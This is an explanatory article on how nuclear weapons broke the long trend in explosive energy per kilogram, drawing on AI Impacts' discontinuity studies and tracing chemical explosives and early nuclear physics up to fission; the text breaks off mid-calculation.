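# Nuclear weapons as a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram

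## What is measured: energy per kilogram and breaks in a trend

Nuclear weapons are bombs and warheads that take their energy from the nuclei of atoms. All earlier explosives took theirs from chemical reactions, in which atoms break one set of bonds and form another. The switch to nuclear energy came in the summer of 1945 and greatly increased the energy released per kilogram. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), explosives improved by a factor of three or four in the thousand years before 1940, and in 1940 nobody had yet made one twice as effective per kilogram as TNT (trinitrotoluene, a standard military explosive of the twentieth century). Grace reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT by 1945 and about five million times as effective by 1960.

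### Energy and its units

People usually call this quantity "explosive power", which is slightly wrong, because power in physics is energy per unit of time, and energy is what rose so steeply after 1940. The difference matters because chemical explosives are not especially rich in energy. A kilogram of firewood releases nearly five times as much energy burning as a kilogram of TNT does exploding, and a kilogram of crude oil about ten times as much. The energy from a kilogram of TNT would only just bring ten litres of ice-cold water to the boil.

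TNT releases its energy much faster than burning wood does. Wood needs oxygen from the air, whereas the TNT molecule already contains oxygen, and the reaction moves through the solid at about 6,900 metres per second. In a one-kilogram ball detonated at the centre, the reaction reaches the surface in about eight millionths of a second, and during that time the power is roughly 500 billion watts. Chemical explosives were therefore already very powerful in the strict sense of energy released per second, and the nuclear bomb was new in how much energy it released per kilogram.

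The *TNT equivalent* of an explosion is the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. By convention, a kilogram of TNT counts as 4.184 megajoules. A convention is needed because the energy released by real TNT varies, and values used in safety work range from about 2.7 to 6.7 megajoules per kilogram. TNT contains too little oxygen to burn all its carbon, and how much of the rest burns in the air depends on the size of the charge and its surroundings.

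Nuclear explosions need larger units. A *kiloton* is the energy released by a thousand metric tons of TNT, which would make a solid cube about eight and a half metres on a side. A *megaton* is the energy of a million tons. A weapon's *yield* is the total energy its explosion releases. A yield of 20 kilotons is about 84 trillion joules. Yields are estimates, sometimes rough ones. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, put the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons, give or take 3.

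A weapon's yield includes all the energy it releases. When a fission weapon (one that splits heavy nuclei) explodes near sea level, roughly half of that energy goes into blast, about 35 per cent into heat, and the rest into radiation, some of it immediate and some from fallout.

For chemical explosives, engineers have an older yardstick, the *relative effectiveness factor*. This is the mass of TNT that matches one kilogram of the explosive in question:

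$$\text{relative effectiveness} = \frac{\text{mass of TNT}}{\text{mass of the explosive that has the same effect}}$$

The explosive PETN, for example, has a factor of about 1.66, so in demolition work about 0.6 kilograms of PETN (1 divided by 1.66) can replace one kilogram of TNT.

An explosive's TNT equivalent depends on which effect is measured. It can dent a plate, crush sand, throw a weight or push a pressure wave through the air, and its strength relative to TNT can differ for each. Nitroguanidine is rated at 1.04 times TNT by how far it throws a heavy mortar, but 0.95 times by the dent it makes in a plate. In *A Critical Review of TNT Equivalency*, Fuchs, Covino and Baker (2018) go through the methods and find that published factors for a single explosive vary widely, often in tables that give no test method. They would prefer the name "approximate explosive equivalence", and they also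 consider TNT a poor standard because it is short of oxygen.

Errors of this size are negligible compared with a jump of several thousand times, but they matter more for the earlier rise, which was only three- or fourfold in a thousand years.

The last unit, the *yield-to-weight ratio*, is used for nuclear weapons. It is the yield divided by the mass of the whole weapon, in kilotons per kilogram. An imaginary bomb that weighs 4,000 kilograms and yields 20 kilotons has a ratio of 0.005. A kiloton is the energy of a million kilograms of TNT, so TNT has a ratio of 0.000001, and the bomb releases 5,000 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. Multiplying any yield-to-weight ratio by a million gives this comparison with TNT. Grace's figures of 4,500 and five million therefore correspond to ratios of 0.0045 and 5 kilotons per kilogram.

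This conversion compares different quantities. The factor for a chemical explosive is based on a mechanical effect, while the figure for a nuclear weapon is based on all its energy, including heat and radiation. Counting only the blast from the 1945 bombs would cut the 4,500 figure by roughly half.

### What goes on the scale

The jump in 1945 looks much less remarkable when explosions are compared by total energy instead of energy per kilogram. In December 1917 a ship carrying about 2,300 tons of picric acid and 200 tons of TNT blew up by accident in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia, releasing about 2.9 kilotons of energy. The Nagasaki bomb released about 20 kilotons, only some seven times as much. On a chart of the largest man-made explosions, the atomic bomb is a big step but hardly a break in the trend. However, the Halifax cargo weighed more than five hundred times as much as the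 bomb, and no aircraft could have carried it. Energy per kilogram, which does show a break, is a natural measure for anyone who has to deliver the explosive to a target.

For chemical explosives such as PETN, the tables count only the weight of the explosive material, without casing, fuse or fins, while for nuclear weapons they count the weight of the whole bomb. *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, a case study by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses both kinds of figures and acknowledges that mixing them "modestly" understates the nuclear jump.

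The size of the correction depends on the method. One way is to divide each weapon's TNT equivalent by its total weight. The British Grand Slam, a 1945 bomb with a thick steel case for driving into the ground, weighed 9,900 kilograms and had a TNT equivalent of about 6.5 tons. That gives it a factor of 0.66, about half the 1.3 of Torpex, the explosive inside it, because of the added weight of the casing and fittings. A lighter case would reduce the factor less, so the correction for whole bombs is modest, at most about a factor of two. The correction for counting blast alone is about as large, but in the opposite direction.

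The other way to correct the comparison is to count only the weight of the explosive material, which reveals a much larger understatement. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4,600 kilograms, of which about 6 were plutonium. It released about 4,500 times the energy of TNT per kilogram of total weight, but about three million times per kilogram of plutonium.

Energy per kilogram of the whole bomb is the more useful figure for judging what an air force gained in 1945, while the figure for the explosive material alone is closer to a statement about physics. TNT needs only a detonator to explode, but the six kilograms of plutonium in a 1945 bomb needed tons of equipment around them, and an aircraft had to lift all of it.

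### From a jump to a number of years

A *discontinuity* here is a jump in some measure of a technology to well above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which collects such cases from many fields, measures a jump by how many years earlier the progress came than it would have on the old trend. A jump of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and one of a hundred years or more counts as large. The project calls a jump "robust" if a researcher also judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it, which excludes a high point that follows only a few scattered ones.

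To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the strongest rope in the world holds 1 ton in 1500, 2 tons in 1600 and 4 tons in 1700. In 1710 a workshop makes a rope that holds 64 tons.

Rope strength had been doubling every hundred years. From 4 to 64 is a factor of sixteen, which is four doublings, or four hundred years of progress at the old rate. Ten of those years really did pass between 1700 and 1710, so they come off, and the discontinuity is 390 years. In general, if a series grows from *a* to *b* over *T* years and then reaches *c* after *t* more, the size of the jump is

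$$\text{years} = T\,\frac{\ln(c/b)}{\ln(b/a)} - t$$

With the rope figures this is 200 × (ln 16 / ln 4) − 10, which is again 390.

That calculation assumed exponential growth, in which the series multiplies by the same factor in every period. If growth from 1500 to 1700 is instead treated as a straight line, rope gained 3 tons in two hundred years, or 0.015 tons a year. The extra 60 tons in 1710 then amount to 4,000 years of progress, and subtracting the ten years since 1700 leaves a discontinuity of 3,990 years. Changing the curve makes the answer about ten times larger with the same data. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* allows either curve, lets researchers judge which fits better, and leans towards the exponential when the data are ambiguous. For explosives, AI Impacts chose the exponential and calculated a discontinuity of around seven thousand years.

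The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of expected progress made in one step, minus the years that have passed since the last advance. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in one step, the discontinuity is zero. A sudden jump therefore counts as a discontinuity only if it puts the technology ahead of its trend.

The second is that the answer depends as much on how slow past progress was as on how big the jump is. If rope had been doubling in strength every two years, a sixteenfold gain would have been worth eight years of progress, and after a ten-year wait it would have been slightly behind the trend. When the past trend is very slow, even a moderate jump equals centuries of progress. A slow trend also makes the result sensitive to old and doubtful measurements, because AI Impacts calculates the past rate from only the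 first and last points of the trend, without fitting a line through all of them. If the rope of 1500 really held 1.25 tons, the earlier progress was slower than it looked, and the discontinuity rises from 390 years to about 467. The same problem applies to explosives before 1945, since their power per kilogram rose only a little over a very long time and the factors used to compare them vary with the test. A figure in the thousands of years is therefore good evidence that the jump was far outside the old trend, but much weaker evidence of how many thousands of years it was worth.

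### Why this matters to people who argue about AI

AI Impacts studied explosives to help find out whether AI is likely to make a discontinuous leap on the way to human-level ability. Researchers disagree about this, and the answer affects what they should be doing now. If progress is gradual, each new system is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers and governments can find out what goes wrong while the systems are still fairly weak. A jump would skip those intermediate systems, and people would have to rely on whatever preparations they had already made.

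One way to estimate how likely AI is to advance in a sudden jump is to ask how often other technologies have done so. AI Impacts treats that frequency as a baseline to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. The rarer large jumps have been, the more specific a reason someone needs to predict one for AI. The project drew its cases from technologies that people had already suggested were discontinuous, and it says the resulting frequency is at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Nuclear weapons were an obvious candidate for inclusion.

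## Chemical explosives from black powder to RDX, 9th century to 1945

The trend that the atomic bomb broke began with black powder, a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), charcoal and sulphur that Chinese alchemists discovered in the ninth century. The charcoal and sulphur are the fuel, and the saltpetre supplies the oxygen to burn them, so the mixture can burn without outside air in a gun barrel or a sealed shell. Armies had no better explosive for about a thousand years. Black powder was still the only common explosive at the time of the American Civil War and had hardly changed since the first cannons, according to Swanson's history of an American explosives plant, *The World War II Ordnance Department's Government-Owned Contractor-Operated (GOCO) Industrial Facilities* (1996).

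By then chemists knew of stronger explosives. In the 1840s they had learned to put the fuel and the oxygen into a single molecule. Nitric acid can attach groups of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms to a carbon compound, whose carbon and hydrogen serve as the fuel. Christian Schönbein in Basel made guncotton this way from cotton, and Ascanio Sobrero in Turin made nitroglycerin from glycerin.

Fire spreads from grain to grain in black powder, while in nitroglycerin the fuel and oxygen are only a few atoms apart and a shock wave sets off the reaction as it passes through the liquid. This process, called *detonation*, travels through nitroglycerin at about 7,700 metres per second, compared with about 400 for burning black powder.

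The table lists the main explosives up to 1945, with approximate effectiveness factors.

| Explosive | First made | Military use | Chemistry | Speed (m/s) | Relative effectiveness (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black powder | 9th century | 10th century | Saltpetre, charcoal and sulphur | 400 | 0.55 |
| Guncotton | 1845–46 | 1870s, in mines and torpedoes | Nitrated cotton | 6,400 | 1.10 |
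| Nitroglycerin | 1847 | Late 1880s, in gun propellants | Nitrated glycerine | 7,700 | 1.54 |
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1870, for demolition | Nitroglycerin soaked into porous earth | 7,200 | 1.25 |
| Picric acid | 1771 | Mid-1880s, in shells | Nitrated phenol | 7,350 | 1.17 |
| TNT | 1863 | 1902, in German shells | Nitrated toluene | 6,900 | 1.00 |
| PETN | 1890s | First World War | Nitrated pentaerythritol | 8,400 | 1.66 |
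| RDX | 1899 | Second World War | Nitrated hexamine | 8,600 | 1.60 |
| Composition B | Late 1930s | Second World War | RDX and TNT, about 60:40 | 7,840 | 1.33 |
| Torpex | Early 1940s | 1942 | RDX, TNT and aluminium powder | 7,440 | 1.30 |

Most of the thousand-year rise in effectiveness came in one large step in the 1840s, complete by 1847, with little change before or after. Nitroglycerin is 2.8 times as effective as black powder, and PETN, half a century later, was only 8 per cent better than nitroglycerin. The strongest explosive AI Impacts identified from before the atomic bomb was hexanitrobenzene, with an effectiveness factor of 1.80. That is 3.3 times the factor for black powder, but hexanitrobenzene never became a standard military explosive.

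Armies adopted these explosives in a different order. Picric acid was first used in shells more than a century after it was first synthesised, having served as a yellow dye in the meantime. For TNT and RDX the gap was about forty years each. Armies did not always switch to a stronger explosive. TNT replaced picric acid in shells although it is about 15 per cent less effective.

### What armies and manufacturers gained

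Armies accepted the loss of power because TNT is much safer than picric acid. A shell filling has to survive the shock of being fired and explode only when the fuse sets it off. Picric acid reacts with metals to form salts that explode at a slight knock, so shell-makers had to keep it away from bare metal. TNT does not have this problem. It also melts at about 80 degrees Celsius, well below the temperature at which it decomposes, so factories could melt it with steam and pour it into shells. According to Swanson, armies preferred TNT in the First World War because it worked reliably with the fuse.

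Alfred Nobel had also traded power for safety in 1867. Pure nitroglycerin was so sensitive that it killed many of the people who made and carried it, including Nobel's younger brother. Soaking it into a porous earth lowered its relative effectiveness factor from 1.54 to 1.25 but produced sticks that a miner could carry in a box.

Detonation speed rose by a factor of about twenty from black powder to RDX, far more than effectiveness did. Higher speed adds no energy, but it raises the pressure, which matters much more for shattering steel or rock than for pushing earth or propelling a bullet. Guns kept using slower-burning powders because a charge that detonates in the breech bursts the barrel.

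Price and supply mattered at least as much, because armies wanted explosives in hundreds of thousands of tons. In both world wars, manufacturers mixed TNT with ammonium nitrate, which is cheaper and easier to obtain. Ammonium nitrate alone has a factor of only 0.32, but a mixture of four parts TNT to one part ammonium nitrate has a factor of about 1.10. The mixture is better than either ingredient alone because the ammonium nitrate supplies oxygen that TNT lacks. When supplies were tighter, factories used equal parts, which lowered the factor to 0.91.

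### RDX, from a patent to 14,000 tons a month

RDX was known long before it was used as an explosive. Georg Friedrich Henning patented the compound in Germany in 1899 and mentioned only medical uses. German chemists recognised it as a powerful explosive during the First World War, but it cost too much for the army to adopt. Its starting material, hexamine, is made from formaldehyde and ammonia, and formaldehyde is made from methanol. *The Manufacture of R.D.X. in Great Britain* (Simmons, Forster and Bowden, 1948) attributes the early lack of interest to the high price of methanol.

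British work on RDX began in 1922 at the research department of Woolwich Arsenal in London, which gave the explosive its name (Research Department Explosive). The existing production method was dangerous and left unstable by-products. Chemists at Woolwich developed a continuous process that destroyed the by-products as it ran, and by 1933 they had a small unit that could produce 75 pounds an hour. Swanson instead dates the start of the search to the late 1930s, when the British learned that only a direct hit with TNT could sink Germany's new submarines. Simmons and his co-authors worked in the British explosives factories and laboratories, so their earlier dates are probably more accurate, though the submarines may well explain the hurry at the end of the decade.

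Large-scale production of RDX was difficult mostly because of the acid it required. According to Simmons and colleagues, making a ton of RDX took about 11 tons of concentrated nitric acid. The plant could recover about 9 tons of this in diluted form and reconcentrate it using sulphuric acid, which became diluted in turn. A factory making 60 tons of RDX a week would have to reconcentrate 270 tons of sulphuric acid a day. The government chose a site near Bridgwater, in Somerset, on 26 August 1939, eight days before Britain entered the war. To supply the process with water, the builders dug a new river about five miles long across the marshland.

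Bridgwater made its first RDX in August 1941, with a capacity of 90 tons a week that later grew to 180. Two more units at Bishopton in Scotland added 120 tons a week by November 1944. The 1933 unit, running day and night, could have made less than six tons a week. The process also came to use less nitric acid, falling from 2.8 tons per ton of RDX, after recovery, in early 1942 to 1.9 tons three years later.

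This was still far less than the armed forces wanted, so the British turned to North America. The US Army had tested RDX in 1929 and judged it too expensive and too sensitive, and the big American manufacturers were content with TNT. After a British scientific mission brought over the Woolwich process in 1940, the chemical company DuPont built a plant in Indiana that copied it, including its high acid consumption. Meanwhile, Werner Bachmann, a chemist at the University of Michigan, found a cheaper process that replaced much of the nitric acid with ammonium nitrate and acetic anhydride. It could in principle produce two molecules of RDX from each molecule of hexamine, while the Woolwich process produced at most one.

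Acetic anhydride was an ordinary industrial chemical, which the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, a subsidiary of Kodak, made in bulk for photographic film. The company had no experience with explosives, but in June 1942 the government had it start on the Holston Ordnance Works, a new plant next to its existing one in Kingsport. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Holston Ordnance Works* puts the original cost estimate at almost $77 million and the workforce at nearly 7,000, and calls the plant the largest maker of high explosives in the world in 1944. At the end of that year, Holston and the Indiana plant together produced about 23,000 tons of Composition B a month, containing roughly 14,000 tons of RDX.

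Pure RDX was too sensitive to load into bombs. Mixing it with TNT and a little wax made it safe enough to melt and pour, but somewhat less effective. Composition B was used in conventional bombs and in the Nagasaki bomb, where it squeezed the plutonium. Torpex was used mainly under water, where its aluminium prolongs the pressure pulse. Depth charges filled with Torpex were up to 50 per cent more destructive than those filled with TNT, a larger gain than would be expected from its factor of 1.30.

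Even so, RDX never displaced TNT. Swanson counts at least 15 plants in the United States that made TNT during the war, and it remained popular because it was plentiful. The new mixtures gave about a third more explosive power per kilogram. Weekly output of RDX rose from under six tons at Woolwich in 1933 to more than three thousand in the United States alone in 1944. Money and wartime urgency could multiply the tonnage by several hundred, but they could do very little to raise the energy in each kilogram, because chemistry limits it.

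### Ten electronvolts per molecule

Chemists measure energy on the scale of single molecules in *electronvolts*. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. TNT releases 4.184 megajoules per kilogram by convention, and 227 grams of it contain 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. Each molecule therefore releases

$$\frac{4.184\times10^{6}\ \text{J/kg}\times 0.227\ \text{kg/mol}}{6.02\times10^{23}\ \text{per mol}}\approx 1.58\times10^{-18}\ \text{J}\approx 9.8\ \text{eV}$$

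or about 10 electronvolts. A TNT molecule has 21 atoms (seven of carbon, five of hydrogen, three of nitrogen and six of oxygen), so this is slightly under half an electronvolt per atom.

The figure is low because it is the difference between two larger ones. When TNT explodes, the bonds between its atoms must break before the atoms can form nitrogen, water and the oxides of carbon. Breaking a bond takes energy, typically 3 or 4 electronvolts for the single bonds in such a molecule. Forming the new bonds releases more energy than breaking the old ones absorbs, and the surplus drives the explosion.

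A chemist who wants more energy from an explosive can do little to improve the products, because their bonds are already among the strongest in chemistry. The triple bond between two nitrogen atoms takes nearly 10 electronvolts to break, and the bond in carbon monoxide about 11. It helps to supply enough oxygen to burn all the carbon, as ammonium nitrate does for TNT. Beyond that, the way to gain energy is to start from a molecule with weaker bonds. Such a molecule tends to fall apart more easily, which has made progress hard, though some energetic molecules are surprisingly sturdy. For comparison, a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts when it splits.

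Fuels appear to hold far more energy per kilogram than explosives because their figures leave out the oxygen they take from the air. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) reproduces a table that lists gasoline at 44.4 megajoules per kilogram, but a kilogram of gasoline needs about 3.5 kilograms of oxygen to burn completely. Spread over all 4.5 kilograms, the energy is just under 10 megajoules per kilogram, a little over twice that of TNT. Including the nitrogen that comes with the oxygen in air lowers it to about 2.8, which is less than TNT and slightly less than gunpowder.

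Fuel-air and thermobaric bombs spread fuel in a cloud and burn it with the oxygen around the target. Russia announced in 2007 that it had tested one weighing about seven tons that released as much energy as 44 tons of TNT, about six times its own weight. If Russia's figure is right, the bomb released far more energy per kilogram than a chemical explosive can, because most of the material that reacted was oxygen from the air, which the bomb did not have to carry.

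The most energy a chemical reaction could release is probably about 216 megajoules per kilogram, some fifty times as much as TNT, from loose hydrogen atoms joining into ordinary hydrogen molecules. The figure is so high because hydrogen is the lightest element and the bond between its atoms is strong, but nobody knows how to store loose hydrogen atoms by the kilogram. Beryllium burning in pure oxygen releases about 24 megajoules per kilogram with the oxygen counted, nearly six times as much as TNT, but the product is a solid, and an explosive needs hot gas to push on its surroundings. The Nagasaki bomb, weighed whole with its steel and its tons of chemical explosive, released nearly ninety times more energy per kilogram than the hydrogen reaction would.

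### What came after 1945

No chemical explosive in military use that carries all its own ingredients has yet reached twice the effectiveness of TNT. The one that armies adopted most widely after RDX is its close relative HMX, a by-product of Bachmann's process, which has a factor of 1.70. CL-20, first made by a US Navy laboratory in California in 1987, has a factor of about 1.90. It is practical but expensive, and its use has stayed limited. A few newer compounds have similar factors, up to about 1.95.

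No explosive rated at more than twice the power of TNT per kilogram has gone beyond the laboratory. Octanitrocubane is a cube of eight carbon atoms with a nitro group on each corner. The cube forces the carbon bonds into unnatural angles, and the strain stores extra energy. Chemists in Chicago made it in 1999, but only in small amounts and after a long series of steps, so its predicted power of 2.38 times TNT has not been tested with a proper charge. Tables also list octaazacubane, a cube of eight nitrogen atoms, at more than five times TNT, but it exists only in calculations.

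Qian, Mardyukov and Schreiner (2025), in *Preparation of a neutral nitrogen allotrope hexanitrogen C2h-N6*, reported in *Nature* that they had made hexanitrogen, a chain of six nitrogen atoms previously known only from calculations. They formed it in a gas at room temperature, trapped it in solid argon at 10 degrees above absolute zero, and identified it by the light it absorbs. When they replaced some of the nitrogen with a heavier isotope, the absorption lines shifted as expected for hexanitrogen. They also made a film of pure hexanitrogen at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

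Hexanitrogen contains no oxygen and releases energy without combustion. Its six atoms rearrange into three ordinary nitrogen molecules, whose triple bonds are far stronger than the bonds in the original chain. Qian and colleagues calculate that this releases 185 kilocalories per mole, or about 8 electronvolts per molecule. A molecule of TNT releases more, so a Chemistry World caption is wrong to credit hexanitrogen with the record per molecule. But a hexanitrogen molecule weighs little more than a third as much as a TNT molecule, so it releases 2.2 times as much energy per kilogram.

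This number is not directly comparable with the factors above, because Qian and colleagues rate RDX and HMX at only 1.15 times TNT by weight, while the engineers' table gives 1.60 and 1.70. They put hexanitrogen at 1.9 times HMX, which would be slightly above 3 on the engineers' scale if that ratio carried over. But they predict a detonation speed of 8,930 metres per second, only slightly above that of RDX, and a slightly lower pressure, because hexanitrogen should form a less dense crystal. It might therefore be no better at shattering things than RDX, which dates from 1899.

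At the low rating of 1.15 times TNT, RDX releases about 4.8 megajoules per kilogram, while gunpowder releases 3 in Grace's table. Energy per kilogram therefore less than doubled over a thousand years. The usual three- or fourfold figure is due in good part to modern explosives releasing their energy faster and more forcefully.

Hexanitrogen is a long way from use. Qian and colleagues calculate that half of it would decay in about 36 milliseconds at room temperature, though it should last for more than a century at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Schreiner told Chemistry World that it would make an excellent rocket fuel and that a chain of ten nitrogen atoms looks feasible. Philipp Wagner, a chemist in Tübingen who commented on the work, was unsure whether the molecule would have any applications, and the team says in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Chemical Energy Storage* that it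 has no energy-storage technology yet. Other chemists place their hopes in a crystal in which single bonds join all the nitrogen atoms. Benchafia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A polymeric nitrogen N6–N2 system with enhanced stability at low pressure*, describe it as still the ultimate material of this kind. It was first made in 2004, at more than 2,000 degrees and about a million times atmospheric pressure.

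## The discovery of nuclear energy and why it is millions of times denser, 1896 to 1939

Long before physicists knew how to release the energy in atoms, they knew there was far more of it than chemistry could release. The first evidence came from radioactivity. In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel noticed that uranium minerals blackened photographic plates without exposure to light. Marie and Pierre Curie then found other elements that gave off similar rays, including radium. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured that radium gave off about 100 calories of heat per gram every hour, enough to melt more than its own weight of ice.

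The most energetic chemical reaction known at the time, hydrogen burning in oxygen, releases about 4,000 calories for each gram of water it makes. At the rate radium gives off heat, that energy would run out in 40 hours, but the radium stayed warm month after month.

In May 1903, Rutherford and Soddy, at McGill University in Montreal, estimated the total energy that radium would release. A decaying atom emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), whose energy they estimated at about 6 million electronvolts. They multiplied this by the number of atoms in a gram and allowed for the five stages of decay then known, each of which had to produce at least one particle. The total was at least 20,000 times the energy of burning hydrogen, and possibly a million times. Modern values for radium and all its decay products give slightly under a million times.

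Rutherford and Soddy also noted that radioactive elements behave chemically like any others, so they thought all atoms probably contained such energy, and that it might explain how the Sun keeps shining. But nobody could speed up its release. Half of a sample of radium takes about 1,600 years to decay, whatever a chemist does to it. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, nobody before 1919 had managed to alter the decay of a radioactive nucleus or break up a stable one.

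### The missing mass

In 1905 Albert Einstein concluded that mass and energy are equivalent, with the relation

$$E = mc^2$$

where *c* is the speed of light. Because *c*² is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, a tiny loss of mass corresponds to a great deal of energy. Einstein suggested radium salts as a possible test. As Smyth points out, turning a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would give 25 billion kilowatt-hours, whereas burning a kilogram of coal gives 8.5. Coal therefore loses about one part in three billion of its mass when it burns, which no balance could detect.

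The mass lost when a nucleus forms is large enough to measure. After the First World War, Francis Aston built the mass spectrograph in Cambridge, an instrument that sorts charged atoms by mass using electric and magnetic fields. He found that atomic masses are very close to whole numbers, but not exact. In modern atomic mass units, four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.0313, while a helium atom, which can form from them, weighs 4.0026, about 0.7 per cent less.

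The British astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that this missing mass could power the stars. A year later the physicist Owen Richardson told the British Association that atomic energy would be an "illimitable supply of power" if anyone could intensify and control it, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* (1921).

A nucleus consists of protons, which carry positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Physicists call both of them *nucleons*. The *binding energy* of a nucleus is the energy needed to pull it apart into separate nucleons, and it equals the missing mass times *c*²:

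$$B = (Zm_p + Nm_n - M)\,c^2$$

Here *Z* and *N* are the numbers of protons and neutrons, *m*ₚ and *m*ₙ are their masses, and *M* is the mass of the nucleus. Despite its name, binding energy is energy the nucleus has already released, so a bomb cannot use it. The useful fuels are loosely bound nuclei, which can still release energy by becoming more tightly bound.

Dividing the binding energy by the number of nucleons makes different nuclei comparable.

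| Nucleus | Nucleons | Binding energy per nucleon (million electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Deuterium (heavy hydrogen) | 2 | 1.1 |
| Lithium-6 | 6 | 5.3 |
| Helium-4 | 4 | 7.1 |
| Carbon-12 | 12 | 7.7 |
| Nickel-62 | 62 | 8.8 |
| Tin-118 | 118 | 8.5 |
| Uranium-235 | 235 | 7.6 |

Plotted against mass, these values rise steeply, with some jumps among the lightest nuclei, to a broad maximum at about 60 nucleons, then fall slowly towards uranium. Any reaction that moves nucleons towards the maximum releases energy, so light nuclei release it by joining (*fusion*) and heavy ones by splitting (*fission*).

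Two forces produce this shape. The strong nuclear force pulls nucleons together, but its range is so short that each nucleon attracts only its near neighbours. A nucleon at the surface has fewer neighbours than one inside, and in a small nucleus nearly all the nucleons are at the surface. Joining two small nuclei gives many of their nucleons more neighbours, which releases the energy of fusion.

Electrical repulsion has a long range, so every proton in a nucleus repels every other. A helium nucleus has one pair of protons, and a uranium nucleus has 4,186 pairs. Beyond about 60 nucleons, the growing repulsion outweighs the benefit of having a smaller share of the nucleons at the surface, and the binding energy per nucleon falls as nuclei get larger.

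The table allows a rough estimate of the energy from both fuels. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits into two pieces about the size of tin nuclei, it releases about 0.9 million electronvolts per nucleon, or some 210 million in total. When lithium-6 and deuterium turn into two helium nuclei, they release about 22 million electronvolts in total. This is far less than fission releases per reaction, but with only eight nucleons involved, it comes to 2.8 million per nucleon, about three times as much as fission. Nucleons all weigh about the same, so fusion also releases about three times as much energy per kilogram.

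### Moonshine and the chain reaction, 1932 to 1934

In 1932 two physicists in Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, fired protons at lithium and split it into pairs of helium nuclei. Smyth uses their experiment to check Einstein's equation. The lithium and the proton together weighed 8.0241 units and the two helium nuclei 8.0056, so 0.0185 units had disappeared. By *E* = *mc*², the lost mass should have released 17.2 million electronvolts, and the measured energy was about 17 million.

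Seven grams of lithium and one gram of hydrogen would yield about half a million kilowatt-hours if all their nuclei reacted. But an atom is about ten thousand times wider than its nucleus, and a proton shot into a piece of lithium nearly always loses its energy to the electrons before it hits a nucleus. The few protons that hit a nucleus released much more energy than they had carried, but the experiments always used far more energy than they produced.

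Rutherford told the British Association on 11 September 1933 that experiments had shown the hope of releasing energy by splitting atoms to be "moonshine", according to a one-sentence cable from London in the Otago Daily Times, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933). He was correct about proton beams, and nobody has ever built a power station or a bomb that works by firing protons at lithium.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany for London, read about the speech and was annoyed by it. James Chadwick, also in Cambridge, had discovered the neutron the year before. Because a neutron has no charge, it loses no energy to the electrons it passes, and nuclei do not repel it. But every neutron had to come from a particle beam or from scarce radium. By his later account, Szilard was crossing a street that autumn when it occurred to him that if some element released two neutrons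 whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would supply its own neutrons and multiply.

This is a *chain reaction*. Smyth compares it to lighting a fire, where one match is enough because the burning fuel ignites the fuel next to it. Szilard's 1934 patent application included a calculation of the thickness of material needed to keep the reaction going. He had worked out the main idea of the atomic bomb, but he did not know which element to use, and wrongly suspected beryllium.

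### Barium in the uranium

Physicists were already studying the right element, uranium. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons and produced at least four new radioactive substances. Later work raised the number to nine, and physicists assigned six of them to elements heavier than uranium. They assumed that a neutron could at most knock a small piece off a nucleus. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium might be breaking into large fragments, but she did no experiment to test the idea and hardly anyone pursued it.

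In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were studying the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. They thought that some of the products were radium, which is chemically similar to barium, and they tried to separate the two. They could not, although a known isotope of radium separated easily in the same experiment. They had to conclude that the "radium" was barium, whose atoms have little more than half the mass of uranium atoms.

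Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, the physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany that July. She was spending Christmas in Sweden with her nephew, the physicist Otto Robert Frisch. On a walk they worked out what had happened, and they published their explanation in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939). They treated the nucleus as a drop of liquid. The attraction between nucleons acts like surface tension and keeps the drop round, while the electrical repulsion between protons pushes outwards. They estimated that these two effects would roughly cancel in a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so its nucleus is only just stable, and if it starts to wobble it can stretch, form a waist and divide in two.

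A slow neutron can start the wobble because absorbing it releases binding energy. Uranium-235 releases about 6.5 million electronvolts, slightly more than the roughly 6 million needed to stretch the drop to breaking point. Uranium-238, which makes up 99.3 per cent of natural uranium, releases only about 4.8 million, so the neutron must be moving fast enough to supply the rest.

Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen in the early hours of 13 January 1939. He and Meitner called the process fission, a word he borrowed from biologists, who used it for the division of bacteria.

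### Two hundred million electronvolts from electrical repulsion

Meitner and Frisch used two methods to calculate the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits. Stuewer (2013), in *An Act of Creation*, reconstructs their conversation from Frisch's recollections. Meitner knew the curve of nuclear masses well enough to estimate the missing mass in her head, which corresponded to about 200 million electronvolts. Frisch calculated the energy the two fragments would gain by repelling each other once they separated, and got about the same.

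Frisch's calculation needs only the law that describes the repulsion between charged balls. Two nuclei with *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ protons, whose centres are a distance *d* apart, have an electrical energy of

$$U = 1.44\ \frac{Z_1 Z_2}{d}$$

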